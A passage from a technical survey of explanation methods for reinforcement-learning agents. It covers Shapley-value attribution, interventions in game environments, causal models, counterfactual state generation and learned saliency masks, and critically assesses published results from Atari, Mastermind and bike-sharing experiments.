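Mixing up the last two columns leads to mistakes. In a gridworld from the 2023 paper, the best move is north in all four states, so hiding a coordinate can't affect the agent's behaviour or its return. Yet Shapley values for $Q^\pi$ give the vertical coordinate −0.5 in the first state, because it shows that the goal is still two steps away. The reverse error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is zero everywhere and every square gets zero credit for the prediction, but the outcome calculation gives most credit to the two opposing marks the agent has to block. The value-based saliency scores in the previous section explain predictions, although people often read them as explanations of the agent's behaviour.

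The same feature can contribute positively to the agent's return and negatively to its predicted return. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. Beechey and colleagues find that this clue gets positive credit for the next guess and for the return, because it narrows the search. It gets negative credit for the predicted return, because the clue "none right" would have identified the code at once.

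People can read too much into attributions even when they are correctly defined. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that in an earlier paper they had accidentally swapped the contributions of the horizontal and vertical coordinates in a taxi simulation, and had then interpreted the swapped values. They attributed the mistake to looking at only some of the feature combinations in the Shapley sum. The mistake suggests that an explanation can sound sensible to experts even when the attributions behind it are wrong.

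### Estimating the conditional average

An exact calculation has to include every state for every set of known features. One of the larger examples in the 2025 paper is Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states. A single explanation can involve 65,536 feature sets and so over 11 billion terms, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit of exact computation.

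Sampling reduces the computation. The analyst puts the features in a random order and lets $C$ be those that come before feature $i$. They draw one visited state that matches the present state on $C$ and $i$, and another that matches it on $C$ alone. The difference between the policy's outputs on the two states is one estimate of feature $i$'s contribution, and the average over many repetitions approaches the Shapley value. Beechey and colleagues outlined this procedure but did not test it. Matching states may be hard to find, so for large problems they suggest training a generative model on the agent's stored experience, as Frye and colleagues did for ordinary datasets. But such a model can make mistakes, and some of the states it generates may again be impossible.

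*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that avoids generating states. It trains a network to predict $\pi(s,a)$ from a state with some features hidden. The training data are states the agent visits while following its policy, each paired with a randomly chosen action and a random set of hidden features. Each hidden feature is replaced by a value outside the normal range. This is legitimate because the network, unlike the original policy, is trained on inputs containing that value. States that differ only in their hidden features give the network identical inputs but may have different targets, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of those targets, which is the conditional average. The policy runs only on complete, visited states.

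A second network, $\hat\phi$, then learns to output the Shapley values of all the features at once. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mu(s_C,a) - \mu(\emptyset,a) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Big|^2,$$

where $\mu(\emptyset, a)$ is the average with no features known. The values assigned to the features in $C$ should add up to the change that those features make together. As in KernelSHAP, very small and very large sets get the most weight. A final step spreads any remaining error equally over the features so that the total is right. Once trained, the network explains a new state in a single pass.

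Outcomes are harder because hiding features changes the agent's actions and therefore what happens afterwards. Each pair of a state and a feature set is a separate reinforcement-learning problem. Beechey and Şimşek train one value network for all these problems by giving it the state being explained and the known features as extra inputs.

They checked accuracy on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where the exact answers can be computed. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of the networks for explaining outcomes fell below 0.01, a typical error of less than 0.1. Whether that is small depends on the values, and an error close to 0.1 in an action probability would matter in the road-sign example, where the right answer is 0.25. Errors in the earlier networks also carried over into the Shapley values.

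In larger versions of the game the exact answers are out of reach, so Beechey and Şimşek reported how much training the networks needed to converge, averaged over ten runs:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the conditional average | Updates for the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

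The computation required hardly changes while the number of states grows more than six thousandfold, but in a separate set of gridworlds it rose steadily with the number of states. The difference may arise because a trained Mastermind agent visits only a tiny part of the game. Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge, because the second network may have learned to explain the first network's mistakes. They offer one 36-feature explanation as a plausibility check. It assigns most of the credit to the three guesses that narrow down the code and almost none to a redundant first guess or to the empty rows.

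They also found a way to train the second network without the first, by replacing each conditional average with the policy's output on one randomly drawn matching state. The individual targets are noisy, but the errors cancel out over training, and they prove that the exact Shapley values are still the optimum. In the small Mastermind game, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact averages. However, it again requires matching states, which are easy to find among 53 states but much harder to find among continuous ones.

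### SILVER and ReShap

Two later papers use SVERL's formula as a step towards replacing a deep policy with a model that people can read. Both start from SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao that uses Shapley values to fit a simple regression to an agent's decisions. SILVER was limited to tasks with two actions and a few meaningful features.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. A convolutional network compresses each stack of four frames into 16 numbers, which serve as the features. From 1,000 episodes per agent, they computed a list of 16 Shapley values for each sampled state, then grouped the lists into as many clusters as the game has actions. For each pair of clusters, they took the state whose list was closest to halfway between the two centres and labelled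 it with the action the original policy chooses there. This gave 36 labelled states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner, to which they fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions.

Some of the trees scored slightly higher than the agents they were meant to explain, including the tree for PPO in Ms. Pac-Man. But a high score is weak evidence of a good explanation. The RoadRunner tree for DQN also outscored its agent, but it chose the same action in only 54.7 per cent of states, so it played too differently from the agent to explain it well. The logistic regression for PPO in Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9 per cent agreement with its agent but scored poorly.

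ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, drops the clustering and trains the simple models on every recorded state and action. The Shapley values now only describe how the policy uses its features. The table gives each model's return as a percentage of the original agent's:

| Environment and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
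| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The A2C agents for the two Atari games chose the same action in every recorded state, so any model could copy them. Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, even though the order of the numbers has no meaning.

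ReShap's returns are not evidence for or against conditional replacement, because the Shapley values are not used to train the models. Qian and Zhao's method does use Shapley values to select training states, but they do not compare these with states chosen at random.

It is also doubtful whether either paper computed conditional values. Both give the conditional formula, but neither method section explains how the average was estimated. ReShap's published algorithm calls SHAP, and if that means the standard package as Beechey and colleagues described it in 2023, the values are marginal. Both papers also include a version of the formula that averages the chosen actions, which Beechey and colleagues had ruled out for discrete actions because adding action numbers is meaningless. Qian and Zhao also list Shapley values as high as 362. A contribution can't exceed 1 for a probability, or 17 for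 an action number in a game with 18 actions, so these values must describe some other output, perhaps an unscaled one.

ReShap's results are easiest to interpret in Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities. Vertical speed had the highest average importance for all three agents. This makes sense for a landing task, but marginal replacement could easily have produced the same ranking.

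### When one value gives away the whole state

Continuous features cause a deeper difficulty. In a recording of a pendulum, a sine of exactly 0.8127 will probably occur once. An analyst who looks for recorded states with the same sine finds only the state under explanation, and the "average" over matching states is just the original output. If every feature identifies the state in this way, then $\mu(s_C,a) = \pi(s,a)$ for every non-empty $C$. A feature makes a difference only when it comes first, which happens in one order out of $n$, so

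$$\phi_i = \frac{\pi(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a)]}{n}.$$

Each of the pendulum's three features would get a third of the total in every state, whatever the controller had learned. The road-sign example has the same equal split, since either entry identifies the junction and each feature gets half of 0.5.

Sometimes the problem is only that the sample is too small. A pendulum can have a sine of 0.8 at two angles and many speeds, and a longer recording would contain near matches. The analyst can then treat nearby values as equal, but has to choose how close they must be. A very narrow band produces the equal split again, and a very wide one includes states that have little to do with the present one. FastSVERL makes this choice implicitly, through how smoothly its network generalises. A network flexible enough to memorise the recorded states could achieve a lower training error by reproducing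 $\pi(s,a)$ from a single feature, which is the failure to avoid. The published tests don't show whether this would happen, because Mastermind and the gridworlds have discrete features. Beechey and Şimşek call continuous states a key challenge because stored experience covers them only sparsely, and they suggest learning a model of the state distribution.

In other cases no amount of data helps. If a deterministic agent always starts from the same position in a deterministic environment, it follows a single path, and any feature that never repeats a value along that path identifies the whole state. The equal split is then the correct conditional answer, because each of these features carries the same information about the action, but it can't show which of them the network uses.

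### States the agent has never met

Conditional replacement has nothing to average if the agent has never been in a matching state. This can happen even in a possible state, such as when the first section's rod leans at 53 degrees and spins at top speed. The controller may have met that cosine and that sine often, but never together with that speed. The formula is then undefined for every set that includes the speed, except the full set, where an analyst can use $\pi(s,a)$.

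FastSVERL would still return scores for this state, but Beechey and Şimşek's proofs of accuracy cover only states that the agent visits with nonzero probability. In other states, the networks extrapolate. The original complaint about perturbation was that scores might reflect a network's arbitrary behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The network that produces the explanation now has the same problem in unusual situations, which are often the ones people most want explained.

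The outcome calculation reaches unfamiliar states even when it starts from a familiar one. A vehicle that can't read the second sign may turn off its usual route, and its return then depends on what the original policy does there. This is less of a problem than an impossible input, because the return from such a state is real and a simulator can measure it. Beechey and Şimşek note that without a simulator, the estimate depends on whether stored experience covers those states.

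### Explanations that change with the route

Because the average depends on where the agent goes, changing one part of the policy can alter the explanation of a decision elsewhere. Suppose the vehicle's route changes to include a third junction, where the sign reads "right, 2 miles" and the vehicle turns right, and that it meets all three junctions equally often. It still turns left at "left, 2 miles", but a distance of 2 miles no longer identifies the turn. The probability of turning left is now 1/3 given neither entry, 1/2 given only the distance, and 1 given the direction. The direction's credit rises from 0.25 to 0.58, and the distance's credit falls from 0.25 to 0.08.

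A defender can fairly reply that the distance should get less credit because it has become less informative. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to understand one agent in its usual surroundings, but it makes comparisons harder. If a sensor loses credit after an engineer retrains an agent, the new policy may respond to the sensor differently, or it may respond in the same way and visit different states.

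The policy changes throughout training, so the explanation networks have to be updated along with it. Beechey and Şimşek trained a Mastermind agent and its explanation networks together. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates per policy update, their errors rose sharply as the agent improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 updates the errors stayed fairly low. Much of the training data comes from older versions of the policy, so Beechey and Şimşek weight each recorded state by how much more likely the current policy is to take the recorded action than the older policy was. In a separate test on a finished agent, this weighting reduced the error, but not to the level achieved with fresh data. The weights correct for the action at a single step, but not directly for how often the older policies reached each state, which affects the conditional average.

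The dependence on visits also weakens the Shapley averaging rule from the first section, which covers an agent that picks at random between two policies. Such an agent visits its own set of states, so the rule can fail if the analyst uses a different state distribution for each policy. Averaging over one fixed set of recorded states restores the rule and makes two agents comparable. All of those states are possible, but the result no longer describes either agent's own experience, and one of the agents might never reach some of the states.

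## The case for changing the environment or generating a whole state

Conditional replacement relies on states the agent has already visited, so it cannot produce a situation the agent has never encountered. An analyst with access to the game can create one. To test whether a ghost affects the agent's next move in Ms. Pac-Man, the analyst can delete the ghost from the game's internal state, let the game draw the screen, and run the agent on that screen.

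Atrey and colleagues object to editing pixels after the game has drawn them, and recommend changing the game's internal record instead. They change the record from $x$ to $x'$ and look at how the agent responds to $\mathrm{draw}(x')$, the image that the game makes from $x'$. The game draws every visible consequence of the change, so an object can't disappear from one part of the image and leave traces in another. If the agent's input is a stack of four frames, the change has to be in place for all four.

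Changing the environment has two advantages over altering the input. First, the game can continue from the changed state $x'$, so an analyst can watch what the agent does and count the reward it collects, whereas other methods have to rely on a value estimate. Second, the changes are to things people mention when they explain play, such as ghosts and tunnels, while a change in pixels may not correspond to a change in any of these.

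### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues sort changes by what they alter besides the pixels:

| Kind of change | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring the screen across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

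In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" manipulation aims to change one thing but unintentionally changes others. Blurring a patch is a distortion, while painting over a whole object may fall into either of the other categories. The classification depends on the concept under study. For example, shifting the bricks in Breakout sideways preserves the tunnel through them but not its position on the right.

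Semantics-preserving changes are useful for testing explanations. If an agent really responds to tunnels, it should respond in much the same way wherever the tunnel is.

### How researchers had used saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers interpreted a bright region as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three. For one of these, researchers placed an extra pellet beside Ms. Pac-Man's usual path and found that the agent ignored it, which supported their suspicion that the agent had memorised a route. The untested claims include Greydanus's interpretation that the Pong agent was exploiting a predictable opponent.

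Some claims would be hard to test, such as that a submarine agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims, consisting of the salient concept, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. They tested three hypotheses of this form on agents trained with A2C, using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the internal state. In each altered state they computed saliency maps with Greydanus's blur, Iyer's object removal and a gradient method. Although the game engine generated the states, the blur and object-removal scores still came from altering pixels.

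### Tunnels, scores and enemies

The Breakout hypothesis was that the bricks are salient because the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. If so, the bright region of the saliency map should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the region became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still did not carry over. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location.

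This is good evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear. It may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The test also measured how bright the tunnel was on the map, not where the agent sent the ball, so it is better evidence about the map than about the agent.

The next two tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, and the hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number at similar intervals. Over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps, these changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, typically because it died early. Yet the score's saliency followed almost the same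 course as in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but in their table only the correlation for the frozen score is insignificant.

They concluded that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied very different results. That is fair, but interfering with the score got the agent killed, so the maps had correctly marked it as important, though they did not show how it mattered.

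The experiment also shows a limit of the method. In ordinary play, the score never decreases, and it is never zero when the agent is halfway across the board. Toybox can draw a screen with an impossible score, but no sequence of moves leads to it. Changing the internal record guarantees a properly drawn image, but not one that could arise in play, so the agent's response may be as arbitrary as its response to a blurred patch.

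The last hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies nearer or further away. With object saliency, the correlations after moving the enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04. The paper also reports no correlation for the other two methods, but its appendix shows a weak one for Greydanus's method. In ordinary play, that method's correlations for the five enemies were between −0.19 and −0.32, all highly significant, so nearer enemies did tend to be more salient. When the researchers moved the enemies, only the enemy with the most data showed a significant correlation, at −0.13. The effect is small, and watching a few clips could easily lead someone to overestimate it.

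Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore rather than to explain, and Greydanus's debugging of the Ms. Pac-Man agents fits this advice. Atrey and colleagues concede that an analyst without a simulator could produce the Breakout changes by editing pixels carefully. An edit that exactly matches what the game would have rendered gives the agent the same input as a simulator would, so their objection applies only to edits that the game could not have rendered.

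### Passing a change on to other features

Many agents receive a list of measurements and not an image, and there may be no simulator that accepts arbitrary changes. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, used a structural causal model instead. This is a set of equations that gives the value of each variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term:

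$$V_i = f_i(\text{causes of } V_i) + U_i.$$

The analyst supplies a diagram of which variables cause which, and the method learns the functions $f_i$ from recordings of the agent. To explain an action, it first works out the noise terms that account for the present state. It then adds a small amount $\delta$ to one feature, recalculates everything that this feature affects while keeping the noise fixed, and records the new action $A'$. The feature's score is

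$$w_i = \frac{|A' - a|}{\delta},$$

averaged over a positive and a negative change.

In their collision-avoidance example, a car has to reach the end of a road as fast as possible and stop there. Its state contains its speed, its distance from the start and its distance to the end. Suppose the road is 100 metres long and the car has covered 60. Ordinary perturbation raises the distance covered to 61 but leaves the remaining distance at 40, which would make the road 101 metres long. The causal model also lowers the remaining distance to 39, so the state stays possible.

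Ordinary perturbation and Wang and colleagues' method also give different scores. The best policy accelerates until it reaches the braking point and then brakes, and it depends only on the remaining distance. (The formula printed in the paper swaps these two cases.) Ordinary perturbation therefore gives the distance covered a score of zero. In Wang and colleagues' method, the scores for both distances peak at 0.502 around the braking point, and speed scores zero throughout. They argue that the distance covered deserves credit because it causes the remaining distance.

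That defence assumes that the distance covered determines the remaining distance, but an analyst could reasonably assume the reverse. The two distances always add up to the length of the road, and the recordings don't show which one is the cause. If the causal arrow ran from the remaining distance to the distance covered, the distance covered would score zero again.

The method also doesn't remove all impossible states. When the analyst changes the remaining distance, the distance covered stays the same, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. The two distances again don't add up to the length of the road. Wang and colleagues' comparison shows that their method and ordinary perturbation give the same scores to features that affect no other feature, so the original problem remains for these features.

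The pendulum from the first section is a harder case because neither the cosine nor the sine causes the other. Both follow from the angle, so changing either one alone moves the state off the circle even if the causal diagram is correct. An analyst can add the angle to the diagram and change that instead. Wang and colleagues do something similar in a crop-irrigation example, where they score rainfall although the policy doesn't receive it as an input. But changing the angle produces a score only for the angle, so the cosine and sine still have no valid scores.

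Unlike the earlier methods, a causal model can also trace effects through time. Wang and colleagues link copies of the diagram, one per time step, and measure how yesterday's humidity affects today's irrigation. In a blackjack example, earlier actions influenced the final decision less than recent ones did. The example also shows a weakness of scoring by actions. Raising the player's hand by one point usually doesn't change the choice between drawing and sticking, so the hand scored zero at most steps even though it clearly matters. Scoring by Q-values avoids this problem, but it can assign importance to features that don't affect the choice, such as crop pests in the irrigation example.

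Wang and colleagues call ordinary saliency "associational", which is misleading. Altering an input and rerunning the network is also an intervention, though on the network rather than the world. Their own method learns the equation for the action from recorded behaviour, so its action scores may partly describe a fitted copy of the policy rather than the network itself. The method also needs a correct causal diagram, and errors in the learned equations bias the scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle with images, which have too many interacting variables.

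### Breaking a correlation and watching the agent

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses interventions to test whether an agent relies on a correlation that could fail. The motivating example is a medical system that learns to treat arm pain as a sign of a heart attack and then recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury. The system's record looks perfect until the correlation breaks, so *ReCCoVER* breaks such correlations before an agent is deployed.

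Their algorithm starts from critical states, where the agent's value estimate is at least as high as in any state it could reach next. These states tend to come just before a large reward. From each one, the algorithm creates alternative environments by forcing one feature to a new value. It keeps only those whose starting state the agent has rarely visited, which in the experiments means at most once. It then runs the policy for a few steps and records the reward.

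A low reward could mean that the agent relied on the wrong feature, or only that no agent could do well in the new environment. To tell these apart, the algorithm also trains policies that see only some of the features. If one of them does much better in the same environment, a higher reward was possible and the original agent was relying on the wrong feature.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested their algorithm on agents they had deliberately trained to rely on the wrong features. In a taxi simulation, they added a passenger description that usually predicted the destination, and they scrambled the destination during training so that the agent had to rely on the description. The algorithm found 16 critical states and flagged the four drop-offs, one at each possible destination, but none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter. In a traffic simulation, the agent had learned to copy the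 car in front and ignore the traffic light. The algorithm flagged the state in which the agent followed that car through a red light.

When they retrained the agents to use the suggested features in the problem states, the algorithm found no further faults. In the traffic task, however, they also let the car in front break the rules during retraining, so the agents' wider experience could account for some of the improvement.

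This is strong evidence about reliance because the failures are real. A taxi that drops a passenger at the wrong place has made a mistake, whatever its network computes on impossible inputs. But the tests favoured the method, since Gajcin and Dusparic knew which fault to look for and compared only three or four sets of features in each task. They also had to pick out the problem areas by hand. The method requires features that an analyst can set separately, such as a passenger's destination, which excludes features like the cosine of a pendulum's angle. It also finds only correlations that lead to failure, so it doesn't answer most of the questions people ask about an agent that is working well.

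### Generating a state that changes the action

The analyst can also work in reverse, choosing a different action and then looking for the smallest change to the state that would make the agent take it. The result is a *counterfactual state*, a complete alternative state that helps explain why the agent did not take the other action. Saulières counts only five such methods for explaining agents. Three use generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

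Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) developed an early version for Atari in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and training pushes it to discard anything that would reveal the agent's action. A generator rebuilds the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it learns which parts of the picture go with which actions. To make a counterfactual, the method searches a compressed version of the agent's internal representation for a nearby point where the agent prefers the new action, then gives the generator the action probabilities from that point. Assigning the new action a probability of 1 instead could produce unrealistic frames, since the agent rarely outputs such probabilities.

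A more modest use of generative models is to fill in only a missing region. FIDO, which Chang and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, searches for the regions whose generated replacements would most change the predicted class, and produces a saliency map. Infilling would suit the patch-by-patch methods for agents, because it could replace a ghost with a convincing stretch of corridor, whereas blurring leaves a smear. But if an agent takes a stack of frames as input, the filled-in region would also have to agree with the earlier frames.

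Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. Some generated frames were impossible. One Seaquest image showed the player's submarine in two positions at once, although no training frame contained two submarines. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished, which would be a serious fault in a game like Pong.

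A second study tested whether the frames were useful anyway. Sixty people watched a normal Space Invaders agent and one that couldn't see its own ship, and tried to identify the flawed one. Half then saw generated counterfactuals, while the other half saw the nearest real frame, from a store of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

| Explanation shown | Correct before | Correct after | Named the exact flaw afterwards |
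|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frame | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The real frames were less helpful than the imperfect generated ones, even though every real frame was a possible state. Even among 25 million frames, there was often none close to the frame being explained, so the two pictures differed in too many irrelevant ways to make a good explanation. However, the task suited the generator. Its images never moved the ship that the flawed agent couldn't see, so participants could spot the flaw by noticing what stayed still.

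A counterfactual should also change the agent's action, and many of these did not. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed generated frames back to the agents and counted how often the agents chose the intended action. Their method groups recorded states by the agent's action and trains a generator to translate a frame from one group to another, much as an image model turns a horse into a zebra. The generator is also trained to recover the original when it translates the frame back, which discourages needless changes. Unlike Olson's method, theirs needs no access to the agent's internals.

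| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, standard reward | 59% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its own ship | 53% | 17% |

The agents had five actions in Ms. Pac-Man and six in Space Invaders, so most of the figures for Olson's method are close to chance. Even with the better method, the agents did not choose the intended action for between 30 and 54 per cent of the pictures. The test may be too harsh on both methods, because the generators produce a single frame and Huber and colleagues copied it four times to fill the agent's stack. A stack in which nothing moves is an odd input in these games, and the agents may have reacted to that.

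In their user study, 81 people tried to identify which objects mattered most to three Ms. Pac-Man agents, with one point available for each agent. The average score was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL's. The counterfactuals did not help people choose the right agent for a given goal, and some participants complained about visual artefacts.

### Searching the states the agent can reach

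A search through states that the environment produces can't return an impossible state, such as one with two submarines. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) starts from the present state and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a state where the agent would choose the desired action. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that similarity of features is a poor guide to what could easily have happened, because states that look alike can be many steps apart and states that look different can be one step apart.

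RACCER scores a sequence $A$ by three costs:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S.$$

$R$ is the number of actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself. For two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, $F = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. $S$ is the probability that, because of chance events along the way, the agent would not choose the desired action at the end. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts. A tree search tries out actions in the environment and keeps the valid state with the lowest weighted sum.

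The second cost prevents misleading explanations. Suppose an agent can pick up a red or a blue key before opening a door. The explanation that the agent would have gone to the door if it had held the red key may be true, but it is of little help in understanding the agent's behaviour if the agent always prefers the blue key.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared the two approaches on a more realistic task, a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme with five stations and 38 features, in which an agent decides how many bikes to move between stations. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to numerical data and added two faster versions of RACCER that use an evolutionary search. RACCER-Advance explores future actions, and RACCER-Rewind searches for what the agent would have had to do differently in the past. For 100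 states, they accepted any counterfactual that changed the action.

| Method | Plausible states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 0.001 s |
| RACCER | 100% | 31% | 191 s |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 s |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training first, while the others needed none. RACCER's perfect plausibility follows from its design, and the generator's 82 per cent is probably too high. Gajcin and colleagues counted a state as plausible if no station held more bikes than its capacity, lent out more than its capacity, or had a shortage as large as its capacity. A state can pass these checks and still be impossible, just as the pendulum's (0, 0.8) passes a check of each value's range. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the methods with human users, and two of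 them invented RACCER, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The table also shows that requiring reachable states means changing many features. Even the best method changed nearly a third of them, or about 12 of the 38, because riders keep renting and returning bikes while the agent acts. The search also needs an environment that the analyst can reset to any chosen state, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add this ability to the simulator. A generator needs only recordings, so it may be the only option for a system that the analyst can't reset this way.

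### From a changed state to a score for each feature

A counterfactual state shows a set of changes that together alter the agent's action, but people often want to know how much each feature contributed. Olson and colleagues highlight the differences between the original and generated frames. The result looks like a saliency map, but it shows only what changed. If a ghost and a pellet both moved, the highlights don't show which movement altered the action.

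An analyst could undo the changes one at a time to find out which one mattered. But each partial reversal mixes values from two states, and the mixture may be impossible even if both states are possible. For example, moving the pendulum from 53 to 60 degrees changes both the cosine and the sine, and undoing only one of these changes gives a pair of values that no angle can produce.

The smallest change can also leave out features that matter. In the first section's example of the braking vehicle, the smallest change that stops the braking is to switch off sensor A. That counterfactual leaves out sensors B and C, although the vehicle wouldn't brake without at least one of them.

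With a simulator, an analyst can score a quantity more directly by varying it in the internal record, redrawing the state each time, and averaging the change in the action probabilities. For the pendulum, this gives one score for the angle and one for the speed, and every input used is possible. The same procedure works for ghosts and pellets, but not for quantities that the rules tie together, such as the score and the bricks already broken in Breakout. Causal Shapley values, which researchers have also tried on a robot, combine interventions like these with the Shapley sum.

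These scores measure the importance of quantities in the environment, which is probably what a passenger or a player wants to know about. An engineer deciding whether to pay for a better cosine sensor needs a score for the cosine alone, but changing the rod's angle cannot separate the cosine's effect from the sine's.

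## The case for learning a mask over the whole input

Methods that score features one at a time don't show whether the top-scoring features together are enough to produce the action. A learned mask addresses this. The analyst trains a second network to select a small part of each frame, so that the agent still takes the same action when it sees only that part. The agent's own weights stay frozen. The method needs recordings of the agent's play but not a simulator.

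### Masks for classifiers and for agents

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network of this kind, the Explainer, for image classifiers. It outputs one mask per class, with values between 0 and 1, and multiplying the image by a mask turns the hidden pixels black. One loss rewards masks that preserve the correct classification, and a second rewards masks that leave the classifier uncertain about the rest of the image. Two more keep the mask small and its edges smooth. On photographs that contained cats, one classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8 per cent. The average was 60.6 per cent with the cat mask applied, and about 6 per cent with the mask for bottles, cars, dogs or people.

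Training took up to 12 hours on this set of photographs, but the network then produced masks for 210 images in eight seconds, compared with nearly six hours for a method that optimises a separate mask for each image. This speed also matters for agents, because it lets a mask network cover thousands of states. Beylier and colleagues note that researchers usually make saliency maps for a single agent in a few states and judge them by eye.

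Learned masks for agents are older than the Explainer. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mask network called SSINet on 50,000 recorded states and actions per agent. If $m(s)$ is the mask and $m(s) \odot s$ the masked frame, its loss for one state is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(m(s) \odot s) - \pi(s)\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m(s) \rVert_1.$$

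The first term keeps the agent's output the same, and the second adds up the mask's values, so the network hides as much of the input as it can. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the mask, and Shi and colleagues treat the pixels that remain visible longest as the most important. In a driving simulator, these were the inner edges of the lane markings, especially nearby ones.

Shi and colleagues also let the agent drive on masked frames for whole episodes, a demanding test because small errors can build up. On nine of ten maps, the agent got a higher return with the mask than without it, which they took as evidence that the masks keep the relevant information and filter out the rest. But a mask that explained the agent perfectly would leave its return unchanged. The agent had trained on only one of the maps, so hiding unfamiliar scenery probably helped it on the others. The mask is therefore a useful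 filter but a less exact account of what the agent does with the full frame.

Black fill caused a problem in Tennis, where the feature that mattered was black. Multiplying a black pixel by any mask value leaves it black, so the mask can't hide it. Shi and colleagues avoided this by adding a small value to every pixel.

### Training VisionMask

VisionMask, the method that Zuo and colleagues published in 2025, outputs a mask $m_i$ for each of the agent's $K$ actions. The network has the architecture of DeepLabv3, a model for dividing images into objects and background. For each mask, it makes two versions of the frame:

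$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i), \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s \odot (1 - m_i) + r \odot m_i.$$

Here $r$ is the reference value, usually the game's background. The first version keeps what the mask selects and the second keeps everything else. The frozen agent then processes both, and training adjusts the mask network to reduce

$$L = L_a + \lambda_{ne} L_{ne} + \lambda_{area} L_{area},$$

where the two $\lambda$s are weights.

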